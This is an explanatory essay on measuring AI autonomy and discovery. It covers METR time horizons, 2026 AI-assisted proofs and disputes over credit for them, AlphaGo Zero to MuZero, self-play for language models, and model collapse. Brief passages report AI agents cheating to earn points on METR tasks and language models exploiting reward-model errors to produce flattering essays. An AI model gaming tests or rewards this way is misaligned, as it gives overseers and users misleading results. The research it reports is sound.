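Raters can place the same system at different levels. Suppose an assistant can book an entire holiday but asks before every payment. Someone who looks at what it can do would rate it higher than someone who counts how often it asks. Feng and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, separate autonomy from capability. They want testers to record how much involvement an agent requests from its user, rather than rely on benchmark scores alone.

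All three scales suit one user with one assistant. In a research project, people may leave one stage to the machine while tightly controlling another. A discovery is therefore more informatively described by who chose the problem, who supplied the key idea, who steered the work and who checked the result.

### METR's time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation group METR updates as it tests new models, measures how difficult a task an agent can finish by itself. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%.

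METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. There are more than a hundred of these, and for most of them the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got the points by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If the curve uses the logarithm of that time, it can take the form

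p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would succeed at 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

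METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In mid-August 2026, the newest entry on METR's page was Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The timing suggests that the strongest models of that spring had reached the top of the range METR can measure, so 16 hours is better read as a limit of the test than as an estimate for any model.

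The limit follows from the curve. With a β of 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours should succeed at 67% of eight-hour tasks, and an agent with a horizon of 32 hours at 80%. On fifteen such tasks, that means about ten successes for the first agent and twelve for the second, a difference that could easily be luck. Only longer tasks would separate the two agents clearly. METR (2026) had written in January that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models failed.

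The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. The human times are probably too long as well, because the people METR hires don't know the project as an employee would.

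METR warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate also means that people still have to do much of the work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Unless the agent can tell which group a task belongs to, a person has to check all of its work, and the time horizon doesn't include that checking.

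### Four mathematical results and who did what

The discoveries of 2026 go far beyond METR's tasks, and the people involved have described several in enough detail to distinguish the stages of each.

In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai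 Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network through links with the smallest total weight.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the key idea | Who steered | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff, from a list of prize problems | the agents, according to OpenAI, on a route that two mathematicians had opened | OpenAI staff | the proof checker Lean, after GPT-6 Astra had translated the proof |
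| Finite simple groups | Axiom Math | the mathematicians who first proved the theorem | Axiom Math's staff | a proof checker |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge, with Claude ahead near the end | volunteers, with several proof checkers |
| Minimum spanning trees | people, who had left it open for decades | GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the three researchers | hardly anyone, according to the three researchers | the three researchers |

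Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over it

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how staff directed the AI. After hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, OpenAI's researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two requiring a proof that flows stay smooth and two requiring a counterexample. The staff gave these versions to separate groups of agents.

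They also tried easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems, and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They switched to a better-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received insights this way.

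The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, an average of roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of 10,000 agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

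On this account, nobody at OpenAI supplied a step of the argument. The staff acted like the head of a large laboratory, who decides which projects deserve more people, passes findings between teams and drops what isn't working. Each agent had a lot of operational autonomy, but the project as a whole had rather less. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the staff did more than an approver does, because they stepped in when they saw an opportunity and not only when the agents were stuck.

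The origin of the key idea is more contentious. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method they called forcing, which uses the outside force in the equations. Most experts leave this term out because they assume it makes no difference. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster took up their approach with Alpöge and several language models. On 15 August they used it to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

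Buckmaster complains that OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes only after information about this project had reached it. Buckmaster thinks a model was unlikely to find the route through a smooth force in a few days from the problem statement, since hardly anyone else was pursuing that route. Buckmaster also says OpenAI at first described the human input as very small, and that the team, the easier problems and the use of Codex to write prompts came out only during the conversation that followed. OpenAI later published an account that mentions all three details.

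OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and says that nobody looked up user data to solve the problem. But the pair had been using Codex for their drafts, and OpenAI wrote that de-identified data from this use was unlikely to have helped improve its models, though it could not rule this out. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If that is right, the model cannot have learned the step of 15 August from those prompts.

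The choice of route is weak evidence of a leak, because the versions of the problem that ask for a counterexample allow a smooth force, and OpenAI had assigned every version to some group. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI also says that its proofs differ substantially from the pair's, and that its Euler result needs no outside force. But the rumours did matter, since a mathematician who hears that somebody has solved a problem knows that it is worth a large effort now, and OpenAI says that this is partly why it made one. In that respect the agents benefited from other people's work even if they never saw any of it.

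METR measures a time horizon by how long a person would need, and the Navier–Stokes question had been open for about 90 years, so the 88 hours should not be read as an 88-hour time horizon. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on 20 November, one that needs no outside force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

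Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an early attempt that Claude made with little help. In the summer, a staff member asked an unreleased version to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the process it improved a longstanding result on how many of the zeta function's zeros must lie where the hypothesis predicts. Nobody had asked for that result, although it is closely related to the problem the staff member had set.

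*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how the division of labour changed during work on the proof. By his account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right counterpart in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

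Alpöge gives one example from the proof, which derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related problem about functions. That argument relies on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The idea of imitating this with a chain of operations called theta lifts came from the simplified setting. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand operations in a row when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

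In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but argued that current AI could not have found the proof without a brilliant mathematician guiding it for months. He added that AGI would not have needed the guide. The failed attempt in the summer supports his claim about current AI, at least for the model of that time. His claim about AGI is weaker. No person had proved the hypothesis alone in 167 years, so needing a partner to prove it can't show that a system falls short of human ability.

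The amount of guidance also varies a lot with the problem. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt, according to a Quanta comparison summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers certified it a day later, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then went through the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to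 accept a false one.

The machines therefore checked every step of an argument that nobody had read in full. People had written the library that contains the formal statement, and they had to check that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That is a much smaller share of the checking than a referee normally does, but the argument proves the hypothesis only if the formal statement is right.

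### An idea from a model and a very long translation

The minimum spanning tree problem is like finding the cheapest way to link all the villages in a county by cable, given the price of every possible connection. Since the 1990s, an algorithm that makes random choices has been able to solve it in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the number of possible connections. Nobody had found a linear-time method without random choices until Khanna, Putterman and Song did. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

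Researchers usually gain from claiming an idea, so their statement is more convincing than a company's praise for its own product. But they are still judging their own influence, and people can steer a model without noticing, for instance by how they word a question or which of several answers they follow up.

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom staff, took 24 days to turn a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer can check. The main ideas were decades old, but the agents had to carry out a huge task accurately, and their work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A system can evidently have a great deal of operational autonomy without having to supply a major new idea, while the spanning-tree result suggests that it can supply one in a project of modest size.

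### A finding without a proof checker

Outside mathematics, it is harder to establish what a model found and how. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown in early October.

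Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

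Two groups that search similar DNA data for similar patterns may also find the same thing. A complete record of the instructions that people gave the agents would help decide between these explanations. The agents did a large search well in either case, but they did the part that biologists would call the discovery only if they chose the family of enzymes themselves, rather than being told which one to look at. A proof checker could not settle this even if biology had one, because it tests whether a result is right and can't show who thought of it.

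### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

The rise is so large that it very probably reflects some real change. The 26% figure is much less certain, because a model that rates the work of a closely related model may share its blind spots. For example, it might credit Claude with a plan that mostly restated what a researcher had asked for. Anthropic could test this by having the researchers rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, and outsiders could do the same if they had access to the records.

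Even an accurate estimate of Claude's share of the work would not measure how important that work is. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally large projects and Claude leads 26 of them, all of which tune the settings of existing programs, while people lead the one that determines how to build the next model. The estimate would be 26%, but losing Claude might set the laboratory back less than losing the person in charge of that one project. The importance of supervision is also hard to measure, because a supervisor who rejects two bad plans in a month leaves few traces in the record, yet the work might have failed without those decisions. To measure the effect of supervision, Anthropic would have to let some projects run unsupervised and compare the results.

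*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a smaller project, in which researchers each directed groups of agents to build an openly released model with 7 billion weights. Nine core contributors rated how autonomously the agents had worked. They gave higher ratings for running experiments, monitoring and deployment, and said that designing the network and its learning algorithms depended more on human judgement. The sample is small and the contributors were assessing their own project, but their answers match the pattern at OpenAI, where agents did the detailed work and people decided where to put the effort.

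### What the discoveries settle about the ceiling

The discoveries of 2026 refute the strong form of the ceiling claim, that a model cannot surpass the people it learned from. No mathematician had a proof of the breakdown of Navier–Stokes, and on the available accounts the agents worked out its steps themselves. The spanning-tree algorithm is clearer evidence, because the people with the best claim to its main ideas say they didn't have them. The Riemann proof is less clear, since Alpöge supplied part of the idea, but a model that could do only what its sources could do would not have surpassed him. The finite simple groups are not evidence either way, because people had already proved that theorem.

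A weaker version of the claim still holds. In each of these cases, people had posed the problem, in one of them more than a century and a half earlier, and had judged it important enough to work on. Stating a problem well is a large part of solving it. The models could also check their answers. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that "you can definitely test". That covers a lot, but Williams suggests that a model able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan, and the couple may not know what they want until they see it.

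The models also had the human literature to draw on. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the Riemann argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Combining so much of it is impressive, and perhaps beyond any single person. But these cases can't show how far the models would have got without that literature.

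## Learning without human examples

People have played Go for thousands of years and recorded their best games. DeepMind's first strong Go program learned from those records, but its successor trained without them and played better.

### How a random player becomes a strong one

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. Chess programs had long relied on hand-written rules of thumb about pawns, kings and the value of each piece, but nobody found any that worked for Go, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. DeepMind's AlphaGo therefore started from human play. According to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*, it learned from 30 million expert moves, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

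In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned only by self-play, in which a system produces its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting problems for them.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network and a search. The network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, *P*, and the position a value, *v*, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The search uses these guesses to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and in every simulation it follows the moves with the highest

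Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move, *Q* is the average value of the positions it found behind that move, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has neglected.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three sensible moves, and *c* is 1. (The numbers are invented.)

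| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.2 | 19 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A was the network's first choice, but the positions after B have had a better average evaluation so far, so the next simulation tries B. If these averages stay the same, after 1,600 simulations the search will have tried A about 90 times, B 1,506 times and C 4 times, and will have found a better move than the network's first choice.

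Training then teaches the network to guess what the search worked out. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it reduces

(z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub>

Here *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 otherwise, π<sub>a</sub> is the share of simulations that went to move *a*, and p<sub>a</sub> is the network's probability for that move. In the example, the target for B is 94%, while the network gave it 20%. After training, the next search starts from better guesses and looks further along promising lines of play, and its results become the new targets.

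This works even from random weights because the rules always determine a winner. Two random players produce a nonsensical game, but the network can still learn which nearly finished positions tend to win. The search can then aim for those positions a few moves earlier, and the network learns to value the earlier positions too. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed an understanding of influence and territory. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

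After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but had started from human games and hand-made features.

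DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours. This is direct evidence against the ceiling claim for machines in general, though it is some evidence for a narrower version that covers only machines that imitate.

Much of the system's final strength came from the search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the system trained for 40 days rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

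### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which isn't true in chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using this fact and trained a more general version, AlphaZero, separately on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board.

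| Game | Opponent in the match | Result of 100 games | Self-play games in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 wins, 40 losses | 21 million |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was evidently much better at choosing which positions to examine. Chess programmers objected to the conditions Stockfish had played under, but in a longer match that DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

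The four hours overstate how efficiently AlphaZero learned, because 5,000 specialised processors were generating games in parallel. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero would score poorly on Chollet's ratio because it needed so much experience, even though it used no human games.

AlphaZero needed the exact rules to look ahead, and few situations outside board games come with exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turns observations into an internal state, another predicts how an action will change that state and what reward will follow, and a third supplies the move probabilities and the value. The internal state only has to contain what the system needs to predict rewards, results and the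 search's choices, so it doesn't have to be a picture of the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at the three board games and set a new record across a collection of Atari video games, for which it had no simulator to plan with.

The table shows where human knowledge enters each of the four systems. The search counts as part of the harness because it is software that surrounds the network and calls it.

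| Entry point | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | none | none | none | none |
| Demonstrations | 30 million expert moves | none | none | none |
| Rewards and verifiers | rules of Go | rules of Go | rules of each game | results and scores from each game |
| Choice of tasks | Go | Go | Go, chess, shogi | the same three and Atari games |
| Architecture and learning rule | two networks, hand-made features | one network shaped like the board, symmetries of Go | one network per game, inputs for special rules such as castling | a network that also learns how the game works |
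| Harness | tree search with exact rules, fast trial games to the end | tree search with exact rules | tree search with exact rules | tree search in the learned model, with a list of legal moves only for the current position |
| Guidance during use | none | none | none | none |

### What the programmers built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, a post for the public, that the program's network started with no knowledge of Go and that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

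Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AlphaGo Zero was far from a blank slate. He treated cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three categories. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, the rules, the layout and symmetries of the board, and convolution, a design that lets a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Programmers had chosen all of these, and one project member, Fan Hui, had been European Go champion.

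Marcus compared AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific inputs beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. He suspected that the Atari system would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaGo's extra structure explains part of its success, and the result supports building in the right structure rather than leaving everything to experience. He also doubted that the method would carry over to problems with hidden information, or even to a larger Go board or a game in which the aim is to lose.

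Marcus was right about the phrase "blank slate", but his forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a system that could play both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system had, and that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more knowledge. MuZero played both without using the games' rules in its planning, but it kept tree search and convolution, the two parts Marcus considered most important. DeepMind's AlphaStar system started by imitating human games when it learned StarCraft II, a video game that hides most of the opponent's army.

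A later result supports his doubts about how much these systems understand. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mostly by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then encircled the surrounding stones, which KataGo failed to detect in time. An amateur player learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. In self-play, a system practices against its own style of play, so a mistake that neither copy exploits can persist through millions of games.

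Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) contains the best-known argument on the other side. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their knowledge of the problem, which helped at first, but then progress slowed. General methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, then produced better results. Sutton concluded that people should build in only the methods that let a machine discover things for itself.

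The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Sutton accepts search, learning and even convolution, which are most of what Marcus found inside AlphaGo Zero. But Marcus wanted researchers to consider also building in notions of objects, causes, places and other people's intentions, as evolution may have done for infants, while Sutton expects a machine to discover such notions if it has enough computation and experience. The series from AlphaGo to MuZero supports Sutton's view, because each system played at least as many games as the one before with less knowledge of the particular game, although the series is short and includes only closed games.

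### Language models that set their own problems

A Go program can start from random moves because even a game of random legal moves ends with a winner. A language model that started from random characters would practically never write a working program or a valid proof, so a verifier would have nothing to reward. Researchers have therefore usually applied self-play to pretrained language models.

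*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human-written practice problems but keeps the pretrained model. The same model sets and solves problems about short programs. In a deduction problem, it is given a program and an input and must predict the output. For example, if the program sorts a list and deletes repeated numbers, the input 3, 1, 3 produces 1, 3. In an abduction problem, the model is given the program and the output and must find an input that would produce it. In an induction problem, it is given several inputs and their outputs and must write the program.

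A computer runs every proposed program before it enters the collection and rejects any that crash, use forbidden operations or give different outputs on different runs. The last check matters because a program that flips a coin would be like the television static in the earlier example of the curious robot. The solver would be right half the time and could never improve.

The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The reward for setting a problem depends on *s*, the solver's average rate of success on it:

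reward = 0 if s = 0, otherwise 1 − s

The model earns no reward for a problem that the solver always or never solves, and a reward of 0.75 for one that it solves a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, old problems earn less reward and the model has to invent harder ones.

The table shows average scores on standard tests before and after this training for two open models with 7 billion weights each, one of them already specialised in programming.

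| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |

On average, the programming model ended slightly ahead of similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, with total improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

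The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice stage. The starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, and people had designed the programming language, the three kinds of problem and the rewards. The large gain in mathematics also suggests that the system relied heavily on pretraining. The model practised only on programs, so it must have learned most of the mathematics beforehand and become better at using it.

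### Whether practice adds abilities or sharpens them

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested this directly. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only the first. Training has made the model much more reliable on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

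Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training mostly made the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

About six weeks later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. The original model failed some kinds of logic puzzle no matter how many attempts it made, while the trained model solved them consistently. These gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. Short training on familiar mathematics may therefore mainly make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can give it abilities that it lacked for practical purposes.

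The useful measure of whether a model has an ability in any practical sense is how many attempts it needs to succeed. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so with unlimited attempts it could have produced any game that the trained system later played. Training still did more than sharpen an existing Go ability. If training reduces the number of attempts needed from a trillion to ten, the model has in practice gained a new ability.

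### Learning from unchecked output

*Absolute Zero* and self-play in Go both train a model on its own output, but they rely on an external check of whether that output is good. Without such a check, the results can be very different.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset. They trained the next model on that replacement and repeated the process for several generations. Later models wrote more repetitively and made errors that no model trained on the real articles would make. Given the start of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

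Sampling is part of the cause. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of a text, a generated sample of 1,000 words will miss it with a probability of 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. A model trained only on that sample won't learn the word, so the next sample won't contain it either. Rare words, unusual facts and minority styles therefore disappear first. Each model also makes its own mistakes, which the next model learns as if they were true.

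The experiment discarded the old data in every generation, which developers have little reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original articles, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the case in which each generation adds its output to everything that came before. For fitting a straight-line relationship, they calculated the error exactly. If *E* is the error of the first model, replacing the data gives an error of *n* × *E* after *n* generations. Accumulating it keeps the error below

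E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = E × π<sup>2</sup>/6 ≈ 1.64 E

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if new data replace the old, but only about 1.55 times as large if the data accumulate. In the paper's experiments, language models and image generators also collapsed when the data were replaced, but not when they accumulated.

Keeping the old data prevents most of the loss, but a model needs new information to improve on its data, and a verifier can supply it. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gets 30 right. If it trains on all 100 answers, 30% of its training data is correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would pass 27 right and 14 wrong, raising the share to 66%. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in this way. However, problems on which every attempt fails contribute nothing,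 and unusual solutions can still become rarer, as the comparison by Yue and colleagues suggests.

Some systems have the model check its own answers. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in August 2025, uses one copy of a model to set mathematics problems and another to solve them, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It improved a model with 4 billion weights by about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share, and training on the shared answer makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

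Sutton rejects artificial data more broadly. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, a company Sutton founded with a former student to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The founders call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator and an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. That is a good reason not to trust a simulated hospital or economy, but it applies much less to Go or formal mathematics, where the rules define everything that matters and a generated game or proof is as real as any other.

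### Ineffable Intelligence

Fortune (2026) reported that David Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company wants to build what it calls a superlearner, which would discover everything from motor skills to scientific ideas through its own experience. Huang and Lin sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They imagine such a system could rediscover language, mathematics and science, then go beyond them.

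In April the company raised $1.1 billion for this plan at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first investment round in European history, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The British Business Bank contributed $20 million, and the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* announced a further public investment. In June, when the company chose Google to supply its computers, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product". By September it had hired six researchers and investors as cofounders, including Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the learning rule DiscoRL and will run reinforcement learning. The company's news so far has been about money, computers and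 staff, so the idea remains untested at this scale.

Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". The people who build that world could bring back much of the human knowledge that the company removes from the training text through their choice of tasks and environments. A world with measuring instruments, other agents to talk to and puzzles of rising difficulty would include a good deal of what people know about how science and language develop. The claim that the agent learned without human knowledge would be stronger if the builders made the world without deciding what the agent should find there, as Gaspard partly did with random games.

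It is also unclear how such an agent would learn to communicate with people. Agents that invent a language for their own purposes have no reason to make it resemble English. The company could teach the agent a human language afterwards, and its earlier discoveries would still be independent of human text.

### Where checking is slow or impossible

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can score a finished game almost instantly. A farmer who wants to know which mixture of crops keeps soil healthy has to wait at least a season. With 1,000 test plots each giving one result a year, 4.9 million results would take 4,900 years. Field trials are a reliable verifier, but they are far too slow for this kind of training. Much of medicine, education and economic policy has the same problem, and experiments there can also hurt people.

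A simulator would be faster, but it contains only what its builders know about soil. An alternative could be to learn a model from real results and practise inside it, as MuZero did. But MuZero could always play millions more moves in the real game when its model was wrong.

For an essay, a piece of music or advice to a grieving friend, there may be no fact to check. Developers usually train against a reward model instead. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of relying on one too heavily. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large one rose at first and then fell. The language model had learned to exploit the smaller model's errors.

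The rules of Go define winning, so a program that exploits every feature of them is playing well. Exploiting every feature of a reward model, however, may lead a model to write long, confident, flattering essays. To correct this, developers have to ask people for new judgments, and those people apply standards they learned from others.

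## Testing discovery by withholding later knowledge

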